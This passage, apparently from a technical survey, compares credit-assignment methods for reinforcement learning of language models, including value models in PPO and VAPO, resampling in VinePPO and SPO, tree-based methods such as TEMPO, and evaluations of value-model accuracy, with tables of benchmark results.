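In the earlier example of a 10,000-token answer that drops a minus sign at token 6,000, the error is 4,000 tokens from the end, so the final score of 0 enters its credit with a weight of about 0.0003. If the value model lowers its prediction by 0.3 200 tokens after the error, the faulty token receives about two thirds of that drop, or −0.2. If the prediction stays level until the wrong answer appears at the end, the faulty token gets almost no blame and the last few hundred tokens get nearly all of it. GRPO would at least have given the faulty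 token −0.77, the same as the rest of the answer.

Outcomes still influence early tokens, but indirectly. The value model has to learn from thousands of complete, scored rollouts which prefixes are likely to lead to low scores.

### What VAPO's ablations show

The full VAPO recipe makes seven changes to PPO, and only three of them concern credit: value pretraining, separate lambdas and the length-adaptive λ. The other four are:

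- *Clip-Higher* lets an update raise a token's probability further than PPO normally allows, so that unlikely tokens stay in play.
- The token-level loss averages over all tokens in a batch, as in CANOPY.
- An imitation term trains the model directly on its own correct answers, as if they were ordinary training text.
- Group sampling draws 16 answers to each of 512 prompts instead of one answer to each of 8,192.

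The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics and measured its average score on AIME 2024 over 32 attempts per problem. They then removed each change in turn. They compared their results with those of a GRPO-trained model of the same size from DeepSeek and those of DAPO, an improved GRPO that introduced Clip-Higher.

| Version | AIME 2024 | Points lost | What the part affects |
|---|---|---|---|
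| Plain PPO | 5 | – | – |
| DeepSeek's model, trained with GRPO | 47 | – | – |
| DAPO | 50 | – | – |
| Full VAPO | 60 | – | – |
| No value pretraining | 11 | 49 | Credit |
| No separate lambdas | 33 | 27 | Credit |
| No length-adaptive λ | 45 | 15 | Credit |
| No Clip-Higher | 46 | 14 | Exploration |
| No token-level loss | 53 | 7 | Weight of long answers |
| No imitation of correct answers | 54 | 6 | Use of rare successes |
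| No group sampling | 55 | 5 | Choice of rollouts |

The three largest drops in VAPO's score came from removing the three credit changes one at a time. They show the harm a badly trained value model does, but don't measure the benefit of a well-trained one. Without the length-adaptive λ, VAPO scored five points below DAPO, which has no value model. The table has no run that replaces the value model with a group average and keeps the rest of VAPO, so it is unclear how much of VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO comes from finer credit. The imitation term, which DAPO lacks, could explain up to six points of that lead.

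The points lost by removing each part add up to 123, but VAPO gained only 55 over plain PPO, so the parts evidently depend on one another and their individual losses are not shares of the gain. Only the full recipe had repeat runs, and all three peaked at 60 or 61. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the smallest losses in the table equal about two problems. No run changed α. VAPO matched DAPO's score with 60% as many update steps, but each update takes more compute because it also trains a value model.

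### How a wrong value model misleads the policy

A value model adds no reward, but unless λ = 1, it is not fully immune to the gaming that threatens step rewards.

Suppose a policy succeeds 40% of the time from some point in the middle of a long answer, whether or not it writes "let me double-check this" there. Good answers often contain the phrase, so the value model has learned to raise its prediction from 0.4 to 0.5 when the phrase appears. At λ = 1, the phrase's average credit is the true success rate minus the earlier prediction, which is zero. With VAPO's λ, the credit is close to the average prediction over the next few hundred tokens minus the earlier prediction, or +0.1. The final scores are 0.1 lower than predicted, on average, but GAE assigns that shortfall to the last tokens of the answer. Training will therefore make the phrase more common even though it doesn't improve the success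 rate.

Schulman and colleagues' analysis explains why this can happen using reward shaping, a kind of step reward that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Their formula treats each change in the prediction as a shaping reward and then discounts it by λ. A rise in the prediction and the later fall would cancel exactly without the discount, but with it the rise counts in full and the fall counts very little.

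If the value model keeps learning from actual scores, it will stop rewarding the phrase once it learns that the phrase does not predict the score, whereas a fixed step scorer would keep rewarding it. How well this protects against the error depends on how quickly the value model adapts to the changing policy.

Real errors can be much larger than 0.1. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined an answer in which the model falsely claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. When many continuations were sampled from before and after the claim, the success rate fell by 0.99, but PPO's value model predicted a rise of 0.04. Across many such points, the value model got the direction of the change right 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than chance.

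*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) tested how such errors affect the policy by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems it could already solve, so any sound method should reach a near-perfect training score. With a modified clipping rule, training was stable at λ = 1 and unstable at 0.99. One cause was that the value model's last layer could output any number, and its predictions strayed far outside the scores' range of 0 to 1. Forcing the predictions into that range stabilized training. The experiment shows that value errors do damage at a λ just below 1, but it doesn't show that a policy learns to favor particular phrases.

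### What later work changed

Most later recipes keep VAPO's length formula but use a much larger α. In any long answer, the final score has a weight of about e^(−1/α) in the first token's credit, so α determines how much credit relies on the value model's predictions.

| α | Recipe | Look-ahead in a 10,000-token answer | Weight of the final score on the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | VAPO | 500 tokens | about 2 in a billion |
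| 0.4 | Qi and colleagues | 4,000 tokens | 8% |
| 1.5 | Hou and colleagues; Shen and colleagues | 15,000 tokens | 51% |

At α = 1.5, the look-ahead is longer than the answer, so the value model acts mostly as a baseline that varies along the answer. This makes it somewhat harder to assign blame to a single token, but it reduces the effect of the value model's mistakes.

The most direct criticism of VAPO comes from Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. Their system updates the policy while other rollouts are still being written, so part of each rollout comes from an older policy. Plain VAPO collapsed in this system after about 90 steps. They attribute the collapse to the stale rollouts, not the value model, and their method, SAO, excludes from training any token whose probability has changed too much since the model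 wrote it. SAO also updates the value model twice for every policy update, freezes the value model's attention layers because their gradients were unstable, and adapts GAE for agents by skipping the text that tools return. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with SAO scored 97.3% on AIME 2025 using a Python tool, against 93.5% for GRPO with the same token filter. On SWE-bench Verified, the scores were 29.8% and 27.0%. SAO, like CompactionRL, was used to train GLM-5.2.

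*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) pretrains the value model on answers from policies of varying strength, because a frozen starting policy rarely produces correct long answers. Only 5% of the starting policy's answers of more than 24,000 tokens were correct, compared with 61.8% for the policy late in training. The varied data gave better early predictions and a better final policy, though the amount of data also differed. At 397 billion parameters, the full method averaged 87.3% over five benchmarks, compared with 85.1% for a modern GRPO variant. Each update step took 27% to 40% longer. The paper does not report how much results vary between repeated runs. *Li²SAO* (2026) tries to avoid large-scale pretraining and finds that the errors of the untuned value model become the main difficulty.

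Some methods change the value model's input or how it computes its predictions. Qi and colleagues give it the reference answer, which the policy never receives. This adds no bias, because the reference is fixed before the policy generates anything, and it sped up training on a set of 40,000 problems. On the small set it also made the model overfit sooner. Wang and colleagues compute each prediction as a running total, so that every token adds to or subtracts from the estimated odds of success. This improved average mathematics scores over PPO by 7.0 and 8.4 points on two models. In a separate test, however, it raised the accuracy of predicted directions by only about two points, to 52.7%. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) has the value model generate written reasoning before it outputs a number.

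### A value model or more rollouts

A larger batch of rollouts also reduces noise, and it needs no second network. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO and GRPO across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They measure how closely an update from B rollouts points in the direction that would truly raise the expected score, and approximate it as

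$$\text{agreement} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Here ν is the noise in a single rollout's estimate, and c is the agreement that would remain with unlimited rollouts. A value model lowers ν. If λ is below 1 and the value model's predictions are wrong, it also lowers c, and more rollouts cannot fix this. PPO should therefore have an advantage when batches are small and lose it as they grow, sooner if it relies more heavily on the predictions.

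The training runs largely followed this pattern. On short mathematics answers, the best PPO version led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 rollouts. With 1,024 or more rollouts, GRPO beat PPO at α = 0.1 and tied with PPO at α = 0.5 and 1.5. For agents working in a command-line terminal, whose rollouts are much longer, GRPO needed larger batches to match PPO. PPO led by up to 5.9 points at 128 and 512 rollouts, and the methods tied at 2,048. Each terminal setting had only one training run, and the value models received hidden information such as the grading tests.

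VAPO used 512 rollouts per update and an α even lower than 0.1, so its lead over DAPO might have shrunk with larger batches. Shen and colleagues found a gain at 397 billion parameters with about 1,024 rollouts per update, a size at which Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs had already reached a tie. Answer length may explain the difference, since noise grows with length and Shen and colleagues allowed up to 62,000 tokens, compared with 4,096 for Wei and colleagues.

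Wei and colleagues also ran PPO at λ = 1 on control tasks, which use small networks and simulated machines. At every batch size, it scored within 0.004 of the α = 1.5 result on a scale from 0 to 1. In these tasks, at least, nearly all of the benefit came from a good baseline rather than from using later predictions to refine credit assignment.

Compute use follows the same pattern as the scores. For the terminal agents, PPO with 128 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 512, using 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At 2,048 rollouts, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

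## Testing whether a value model is accurate enough to help

Developers can measure a value model's accuracy before using it to train a policy. How accurate it has to be depends on λ. At λ = 1, the model serves only as a baseline, so it needs to predict the final score better than GRPO's group average does. At lower values, the credit for each step also depends on the model's later predictions, so the model must also correctly judge whether each step raised or lowered the chance of success.

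### Cutting answers and resampling

The usual test keeps the policy frozen and works as follows:

1. The policy writes answers, and the tester cuts each one at several points.
2. From each cut, the policy writes many new continuations. The share that succeed is an estimate of the true value at that point.
3. The value model makes its own prediction at each cut, and the tester compares the two numbers.

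*Bringing Value Models Back* introduces a reasoning value model called GenAC. Its test used 1,024 mathematics problems with one answer each, 14,190 cuts, and 16 continuations per cut. The main measure is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the estimate from the continuations. Because the estimates are noisy, even a perfect value model would show an error of up to 0.016 at points where the policy succeeds half the time.

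A second measure is ranking. The tester samples several possible next steps, estimates the value of each from 32 continuations, and counts how often the value model scores the best one highest. A third measure is direction, on which Wang and colleagues found PPO's value model no better than chance. They compared points spaced from 10% to 90% of the way through each answer, using 128 continuations per point and about 5.9 million in total.

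Ordinary value models do poorly on these tests. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, cut answers to about 1,000 mathematics problems at 5,000 points. Predicting the average score of 40 answers to the same question at every point gave an average absolute error of 0.164. A 1.5-billion-parameter value model, trained at λ = 1 and tested on new data, had an error of 0.161. Its predictions were nearly identical to those averages, so it had learned how hard each question was and almost nothing about how an answer was going. A simple rule that averaged the scores of answers containing the same numbers reduced the error to 0.136, so the model had missed useful information in the partial answers.

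### A cheaper check during training

Resampling is too expensive to run at every update, so developers usually monitor explained variance:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

Here R is the actual final score and V is the prediction. A model that always predicts the same number has an explained variance of 0, and a worse model has a negative one. *T1* (2026), on training agents to work in a command-line terminal, reports an extreme case from trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model. When the value model's learning rate was ten times the policy's, explained variance was −39, meaning that the variance of the prediction errors was 40 times that of the scores. Raising the ratio to twenty increased explained variance to 0.11.

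Final scores depend partly on luck, so even a perfect value model has an explained variance below 1. If half of all prefixes succeed 20% of the time and the other half 80%, the highest possible explained variance is 0.36. A value model can also score well just by distinguishing easy questions from hard ones, as Chen and colleagues' model did, so its explained variance should be compared with the group average's rather than with zero.

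Explained variance also depends on the target it is measured against. Qi and colleagues found that it rose quickly to nearly 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. They had computed the target with λ = 0.99, so it contained the value model's own earlier predictions. When they used the actual scores instead, explained variance fell to a plausible level.

*Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) uses this kind of comparison to set the baseline automatically. Its method, TETHER, mixes the average score of the other answers in the group with the value model's prediction. It fits the weight on each so that the mixture best predicts the actual scores, which gives an inaccurate value model little weight.

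### A value model that reasons first

An ordinary value model reads the prefix once and outputs a number. GenAC instead uses a language model that reads the problem and the partial answer, writes a few hundred tokens of analysis, and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the software divides by ten. It does this about every 120 tokens of the policy's answer.

The prompt also includes the policy's size and its recent average score, because the value of a prefix depends on which model will continue it. This is why a strong general model does badly at the task. OpenAI's GPT-5, prompted without any training for the task, had a squared error of 0.129 with this information and 0.164 without it.

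The researchers trained GenAC in two stages. First, an 8-billion-parameter model imitated analyses that GPT-5 had written, which cut its error from 0.299 to 0.137, about the level of GPT-5 itself. Then reinforcement learning trained it on actual outcomes with the reward

$$1 - (r - \hat{v})^2$$

where r is the outcome, 0 or 1, and v̂ is the prediction. Over many rollouts, this reward is highest when the prediction equals the true success rate. The error fell to 0.051, and to 0.056 in a run that skipped the imitation stage.

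An ordinary value model trained on the same policy is a fairer baseline than GPT-5, and it already had about half of GPT-5's error. On problems like those in training, GenAC's error was 20% lower than the ordinary model's (0.053 against 0.067). The gap was larger on unfamiliar problems, where GenAC's error was 39% lower on the MATH-500 set and about 50% lower on AIME 2024 and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The larger gap matters because a policy in training keeps moving away from the answers its value model first learned from.

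GenAC also ranked next steps better, though it was still often wrong:

| Candidate next steps | Random choice | Ordinary value model | GenAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.604 | 0.711 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.388 | 0.492 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.204 | 0.332 |

Even a perfect value model would not reach 1.0 here, because 32 continuations cannot reliably distinguish two steps whose success rates differ by only a few percentage points.

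The researchers also trained both kinds of value model at five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with ten random seeds each. The ordinary models had about the same error at every size, and their error varied sharply between seeds. GenAC's error was lower at every size, fell as the model grew, and varied much less between seeds. The ordinary models' results may partly reflect tuning. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, their best learning rate was the lowest tried and their best training length was the longest, so better settings may lie outside the range tested.

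### What one forward pass can compute

The paper explains the flat error using complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers. A larger model can do more work in parallel within each layer, but the number of steps that can build on one another stays limited. Some calculations, such as predicting what a computer program will do by following it line by line, seem to need a long chain of dependent steps.

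Earlier theoretical work constructed decision tasks in which finding the correct value of a state is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) time. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that some of those problems cannot be solved in a fixed number of parallel steps. If they are right, no ordinary value model of practical size can compute the values in these tasks exactly. Writing out reasoning removes this limit because each new token can build on the previous ones. The theory therefore predicts that increasing model size alone will help little and that written reasoning will help more, as the experiment found.

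However, the theory shows only that some tasks have values this hard to compute, and judging a half-finished algebra solution may not be one of them. The result also concerns the value under the best possible policy, while PPO's value model predicts the success rate of the current policy. The theory needs reasoning that grows with the problem, as the paper acknowledges, but GenAC's analyses stop at 1,024 tokens. An ordinary value model also reads reasoning the policy has already written, so part of the long calculation is already done.

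Other evidence suggests that the problem lies at least partly in how ordinary value models learn. *Start Classifying* (2026) argues that predicting a single number is valid in principle, but that it is hard to train a model to do it accurately. Its value model still reads the prefix once, but it predicts probabilities for 101 bins between the lowest and highest score, and PPO uses the average. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, this raised the mean score on five competition benchmarks from 15.9% to 18.7%, compared with 16.0% for DAPO. Wang and colleagues' running total also improved on PPO without any written reasoning.

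A Sudoku experiment in *Le Critique* fits the complexity argument better. Venkatraman and colleagues showed the value model the solved grid, which the policy never saw, and got the largest improvement of their four experiments. Without the grid, the value model has to solve much of the puzzle to judge whether a move is right. Where a reference answer exists, supplying it may help the value model with less compute than written reasoning.

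### What better predictions did for the policy

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B-Base trained for 200 steps on eight answers to each of 128 problems per step. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 50.22% with GRPO, 50.39% with PPO using a value model repaired with Yuan and colleagues' methods, and 51.90% with GenAC. GenAC uses 2.1 times as much compute per iteration as PPO.

The researchers later ran GRPO and PPO twice more with different seeds, but not GenAC. GRPO's three averages ranged from 49.50% to 50.22% and PPO's from 50.39% to 51.23%, so the PPO run in the original comparison was the weakest of the three. Against PPO's three-run mean, GenAC's lead shrinks to about one point:

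| Benchmark | GRPO, mean of 3 runs | PPO, mean of 3 runs | GenAC, 1 run | GenAC minus PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 25.07 | 26.18 | 30.00 | +3.82 |
| AMC 2023 | 69.01 | 71.30 | 74.53 | +3.23 |
| MATH-500 | 87.34 | 87.98 | 87.48 | −0.50 |
| AIME 2025 | 22.29 | 21.95 | 21.88 | −0.07 |
| OlympiadBench | 53.07 | 53.86 | 54.16 | +0.30 |
| Minerva Math | 42.97 | 43.82 | 43.34 | −0.48 |
| Average | 49.96 | 50.85 | 51.90 | +1.05 |

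Nearly all of the gain comes from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which together have only 70 problems but make up a third of the average. On those two, the gain amounts to solving about two and a half more problems. On the other four benchmarks, GenAC and PPO are within half a point of each other. GenAC's average is higher than that of any GRPO or PPO run, so the lead may well be real, but with only one GenAC run, we can't tell how much its results vary.

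Training the policy at λ = 1 may have limited GenAC's gain. In the paper's example, the prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.1 when the policy wrongly dismisses a valid solution. Before rescaling, the faulty step gets credit of −0.6 and the steps after it get about −0.1, but a sound step just before the error also gets about −0.6. GenAC's ability to rank next steps would directly affect credit only at a lower λ, where its mistakes could also bias the policy.

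### How accurate is accurate enough

The answer also depends on the number of rollouts. Wei and colleagues calculate the batch size at which GRPO's update becomes as good as the value model's, using the quantities from their agreement formula:

$$B^* = \frac{c_V^2\,\nu_G - c_G^2\,\nu_V}{c_G^2 - c_V^2}$$

Here c is the agreement that remains with unlimited rollouts, ν is the noise of a single rollout, and the subscripts V and G stand for the value model and GRPO. Suppose GRPO has c_G = 1 and ν_G = 400, and a value model halves the noise to ν_V = 200. If errors in its predictions lower c_V to 0.95, the value model gives the better update up to about 1,650 rollouts per batch. If they lower c_V to 0.8, its advantage ends at about 156. At λ = 1, c_V stays at 1, so a value model that reduces the noise gives the better update at any batch size, though its advantage shrinks as the batch grows.

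Wei and colleagues measured these quantities on a simulated running robot. The value model reduced the noise in only 66 of 90 comparisons. When the policy relied heavily on the predictions, agreement with the true gradient also declined during training. A value model that passes the resampling test at the start therefore needs testing again later.

### Smaller value models

If an ordinary value model gains little accuracy from size, a small one might work as well as a large one. Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* that one 1.7-billion-parameter value model could guide an 8-billion-parameter policy but not a 14-billion-parameter one, while two together could guide the larger policy. A second value model helps only if it differs from the first, and two copies of the same pretrained model trained on the same data make almost the same predictions.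 Liu and colleagues therefore trained each on a different half of the answers to every question and averaged their predictions.

The two value models reduced peak memory by 20% compared with ordinary PPO and saved about 20 seconds per training step. With two 4-billion-parameter value models, the 14-billion-parameter policy beat GRPO by about three points. Part of that gain may come from other changes in the method, such as skipping the policy update for the 20% of tokens on which the two value models agree most.

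In contrast to GenAC's tests, Liu and colleagues found that larger value models steadily raised the policy's best score. The two findings are compatible because Liu and colleagues measured how well the policy did with a pair of value models, while GenAC's tests measured the prediction error of single ones. Liu and colleagues tested only Qwen3 models and answers of up to 8,192 tokens.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) introduces POISE, which fits a linear formula to the policy's own internal activations to predict its success rate on a question. This removes the need for a second language model. The policy writes two answers per question, and the baseline for each comes from the activations of the other, which keeps the update unbiased. The formula's predictions were often more accurate than those of a separate value model as large as the policy, and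 POISE outperformed DAPO on a mix of six kinds of task. But POISE predicts one number per question, so every token in an answer still gets the same credit.

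## Estimating credit by resampling from the middle of an answer

The resampling used to test a value model can also replace the model. The best-known example is VinePPO, which Amirhossein Kazemnejad and co-authors introduced in 2024. It keeps PPO's update but drops the value model. It splits each answer into steps, for example at line breaks. At each boundary, the policy samples K continuations of the text so far, and the share that succeed is the estimated value at that point. Each step's credit is the value after it minus the value before it.

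In symbols, with R_k the score of the k-th continuation from the prefix s_t:

$$\hat{V}(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k, \qquad \hat{A}_t = r_t + \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(s_t)$$

This is the δ from the GAE formula, computed for whole steps, with measured success rates in place of predictions.

Unlike a value model's predictions, the resampled estimate is correct on average, because the continuations come from the policy being trained. The useless "let me double-check this" from the earlier example would therefore get an average credit of zero. Resampling also adds no reward, so the model can exploit only whatever flaws the final checker already has.

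### What it costs

The evidence for VinePPO dates from 2024 and 2025 and comes from small models writing short mathematics answers. In *Segment Policy Optimization*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared their resampling method with VinePPO's published results. On competition problems with a 7-billion-parameter model, the two methods did about equally well and better than every other baseline. They did not run VinePPO on long reasoning answers, because they considered it impractical there.

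An answer of eight steps, about the average for those competition problems, has seven interior boundaries. Generating nine continuations from each, with an average length of half the answer, produces about as much text as 32 extra answers. With the same number of continuations per boundary, an answer of 10,000 tokens in 100 steps would need about 4.5 million extra tokens. VinePPO uses the continuations only to estimate values, then discards them. But generating them is easy to run in parallel and requires no gradients.

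### What nine continuations can detect

The standard error of a success rate p estimated from K continuations is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

With K = 9 resampled completions and a 50% chance of success, the standard error of the estimated success rate is about 0.17. A step's credit is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is √2 times as large, about 0.24.

Nine continuations from each point are enough to catch a blunder. If a step lowers the success rate from 0.6 to 0.1, the drop is about 2.6 standard errors. But most steps matter much less. With nine continuations, a step that raises the success rate by 0.05 gets positive credit only about half the time. Each point needs about 800 continuations for a shift of 0.05 to equal two standard errors, and even then the measured shift would exceed two standard errors in only about half of all attempts.

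Training can tolerate much more noise than a measurement of one step can, because each update averages over thousands of steps. At 50% success, the score of a single rollout has a standard deviation of 0.5, and GRPO's uniform credit passes this noise on to every token. Resampled credit has about half as much noise at K = 9, the same amount at K = 2, and more at K = 1, where its standard deviation is 0.71. Neighbouring errors also partly cancel, because each estimate is added to the credit of the step before it and subtracted from the credit of the step after it.

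*Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (2026) reports the same problem with a related scheme that scores every token by resampling. With too few continuations, the scheme did worse than outcome reward alone, and early tokens needed an impractical number of continuations. The paper instead resamples at a single intermediate point, which keeps the total number of samples the same as GRPO's.

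### Cutting where the model was unsure

Guo and colleagues save samples by estimating the success rate at fewer points. A stretch of near-certain tokens can hardly change that rate, so measuring on both sides of it wastes continuations. Their method for short answers, SPO-chain, therefore counts *cutpoints*, which are tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 0.9. It starts a new segment after every five cutpoints and samples nine continuations at each boundary.

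One of their examples, a word problem about selling trees, shows the reasoning behind this. The model had to multiply a price by 24, the number of maples, but wrote 600, the number of pines. It had given the digit 6 a low probability, so the mistake fell on a cutpoint.

SPO-chain scored 56.7% with a 1.1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. This was 6 to 12 points above PPO and GRPO. It also beat VinePPO and spent less time generating text. Segments of two cutpoints did slightly better than segments of five, and segments of 100 did much worse.

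It is less clear how much of this gain comes from resampling. SPO-chain also filters tokens, giving each segment's credit only to its cutpoints. When Guo and colleagues applied this filter to plain GRPO, without resampling, its score rose from 45.7% to 53.6%. SPO-chain without the filter scored 55.0%. Resampling and filtering therefore each achieve much of the same improvement alone, and adding resampling to filtered GRPO gains only about three points.

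### Trees whose branches also train the model

For longer answers, Guo and colleagues turn the continuations into training data. Their SPO-tree starts six answers to a question and stops each after a fixed number of tokens. It continues each of these in six ways, stops again, and then finishes each of the results in six ways, which gives 216 finished answers. A segment's value is the average score of the finished answers that descend from it, and its credit is that value minus the average value of the six segments that share its starting point.

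The tree puts the most samples behind the earliest segments, where they are most useful. It estimates a first-level segment's value from 36 finished answers and a second-level segment's from six, while each final segment has only the score of the answer it completes. Six final segments that share a parent therefore get the same kind of credit as a GRPO group of six that starts partway through an answer.

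The researchers tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and stopped the first two levels after 600 tokens each. The percentages below are for MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, at three limits on answer length. Answers during training were limited to about 4,000 tokens.

| Token limit in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
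| 4,000 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32,000 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

SPO-tree's lead over GRPO shrinks from 11.6 points at the shortest token limit to 0.8 at the longest, or four problems out of 500. SPO-tree mostly taught the model to use fewer tokens to reach answers it could already find, which is useful but a smaller achievement than solving new problems. The GRPO baseline also lacked the filter for low-probability tokens, which had added eight points on GSM8K, so the table does not isolate the effect of the tree.

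The design also becomes less efficient as answers grow. The branches share only the first 1,200 tokens, and everything after that is a single segment with uniform credit. If every answer runs to the stated length, the figures are:

| Answer length | Tokens saved compared with 216 separate answers | Share of the answer in the last segment |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 53% | 41% |
| 4,096 | 26% | 71% |
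| 10,000 | 11% | 88% |

Longer segments or more levels would help, but each extra level multiplies the number of finished answers. SPO-tree's 216 answers to one question are already too many for a single update, so it spreads them over eight updates. Some of the training data therefore comes from an older version of the policy, which CANOPY's recipe avoids.

### The tree already present in a group

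The shared openings in an ordinary GRPO group already form a small tree. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, use it without sampling anything extra. Their method, TEMPO, sets the value of a prefix to the average score of the answers in the group that share it. It then adds the change in this value to GRPO's usual credit:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{[\,r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)\,] + [\,V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\,]}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

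The second bracket is zero except at tokens where answers diverge, and everywhere else TEMPO is the same as GRPO.

In the earlier example, five of eight answers open with the same step, and the value rises from 0.375 to 0.6 at the token where those five diverge from the rest. TEMPO therefore adds (0.6 − 0.375)/0.484, or +0.465, to that token in each of the five, for a total of about +2.3. Sullivan and Koller's analysis shows that GRPO's own credits at that token already add up to the same total, as computed earlier, so at a first fork TEMPO doubles the weight on the decision without adding new information. Where one answer permanently diverges from the others, the second bracket is that answer's own score minus the value of the shared prefix, an estimate based on a single continuation.

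Tran and colleagues trained 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, using the same number of rollouts for every method and at most 1,024 tokens per answer. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 91.0% on competition mathematics with TEMPO, 87.6% with GRPO and 87.4% with PPO. On medical exam questions, the scores were 79.2%, 76.1% and 72.0%, respectively. TEMPO reached GRPO's best accuracy 1.4 times as fast in mathematics and 1.6 times as fast in medicine.

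The size of the gain is uncertain because two results are inconsistent. In the main comparison, which used groups of six, the lead over GRPO was 4.6 points for the smaller model on mathematics. In the test of group sizes, on the same model and dataset, the lead was only 0.5 to 2 points with groups of three, five, seven and nine. The model improved faster on questions whose answers shared more branches, though those questions may have been easier.

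### Choosing where to branch

Work from 2026 mostly concerns where extra branches are worth the compute. *TreeAdv* (2026) branches at tokens where the model was unsure, meaning that its next-token probabilities had high entropy, and gives each segment one advantage computed from the tree. But a model can be unsure about wording, such as whether to write "so" or "therefore", when the choice has no effect on the result. *EPIG-Tree* (2026) argues that such a fork is not worth a branch, while a less uncertain choice between a good and a bad approach can be crucial. *Reinforced Efficient Reasoning via Semantically Diverse Exploration* (2026) partly addresses this by branching where the likely next tokens differ most in meaning. This filters out synonyms, but two approaches with different meanings may still be equally likely to succeed.

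*Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (2026) has the strongest results among these successors. It treats choosing where to branch and using the branches' scores as separate problems. The method groups an answer with the branches that share its exact opening and measures how much their scores vary. A large variation means that the choice at that point mattered, so the method gives more weight to the tokens after that point. The variation never changes the sign of the credit, which seems sensible because an estimate from a few continuations often has the wrong sign. With models that could call tools, at two model sizes, the method did better on average than earlier branching methods on five mathematics and five search benchmarks.

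Branching also saves tokens on agent tasks. *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL* (2026) measured savings of 16% to 38% compared with separate rollouts.

### Re-fed text does not restore the exact state

VinePPO assumes that feeding a partial answer back to the model restores its earlier state, but the internal values differ slightly. During generation, the software stores intermediate results for every token. Re-feeding the text recomputes them in different groupings, and because computer arithmetic rounds, the order of the additions affects the last digits. The resulting small shifts in probability can reverse a near-tie between two tokens and change the rest of the continuation.

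Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect on 40 GSM8K problems with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. At tokens where the model's first and second choices were nearly tied, Matteson sampled four continuations after each choice and took the difference in success rate as the token's credit. Matteson did this three times with the same random seeds, twice identically from the stored state and once from re-fed text.

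Re-feeding changed the sign of the credit (positive, zero or negative) from the first pass at 33.8% of the 636 tokens where any pass found an effect, while the identical repeat changed it at 15.1%. Across six setups, identical repeats gave different signs at 9% to 23% of tokens. Most changes were between zero and a small positive or negative value. In the main setup, credit flipped between positive and negative at 3.9% of tokens with re-feeding and 1.1% with the repeat.

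These errors matter less for training because they averaged close to zero and so add noise without a detectable bias. Matteson also fixed the random seeds, which removes the usual random variation from sampling. With four continuations, each equally likely to succeed or fail, that variation alone gives a credit estimate a standard error of 0.35, so estimates from fresh samples would disagree more often than these did.

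The problem is worse for studies that select "critical" tokens by a threshold. When Matteson selected the tokens whose credit was at least 0.5 in either direction, re-feeding and the stored state agreed on 68% of the tokens that either one picked, while the two identical passes agreed on 84%. Every difference disappeared when the same software used routines whose results do not depend on how requests are grouped, but it ran more slowly. Matteson recommends either using these routines or resuming from the stored state, and in both cases reporting how much identical runs disagree.

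### When the environment cannot be rewound

An agent's situation includes more than text. Zhang distinguishes re-feeding the text, resuming the model's stored state, and restoring the environment from a checkpoint. Re-feeding the text is enough for a mathematics answer, apart from the rounding noise. A coding agent needs its environment restored, because its earlier commands have changed files and started processes. In a sandbox, the developer can save and restore these, though doing so takes time and storage. On a live website, the developer can't unsend an email, undo a purchase's effect on the remaining stock, or bring back yesterday's search results.

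In such cases, resampling from the text alone can assign credit wrongly. If the agent has already deleted a file, a continuation that starts from the same transcript but with the file still present may succeed where the original could not, and the estimate would miss the deletion's role in the failure.

Logs alone cannot always determine how much credit an action deserves. Zhang proves this with a small construction. As an illustration, suppose a website has two buttons and two hidden modes, one matching each button, and is in each mode half the time. In every recorded run, the agent pressed the matching button and succeeded. The left button might always work while the right one works only in its own mode, which would make the left button's success rate higher by 0.5, or the reverse might be true. Both possibilities produce the same records, so we cannot tell from them even which button deserves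 more credit. Restoring the site to the same mode and trying both buttons would settle the question.

When the environment's replies are random, repeated branches are more valuable and harder to obtain. It takes several continuations from the same state to show that a server error, not the action before it, caused a failure. Without a checkpoint, training has to rely on a value model's prediction or on comparisons between separate rollouts that reached a similar point.

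## Weighting tokens without a value model or extra samples

Continuations and checkpoints are expensive, so many methods try to guess which tokens mattered from information that is cheap to compute. Most keep GRPO's group advantage and multiply it by a weight for each token:

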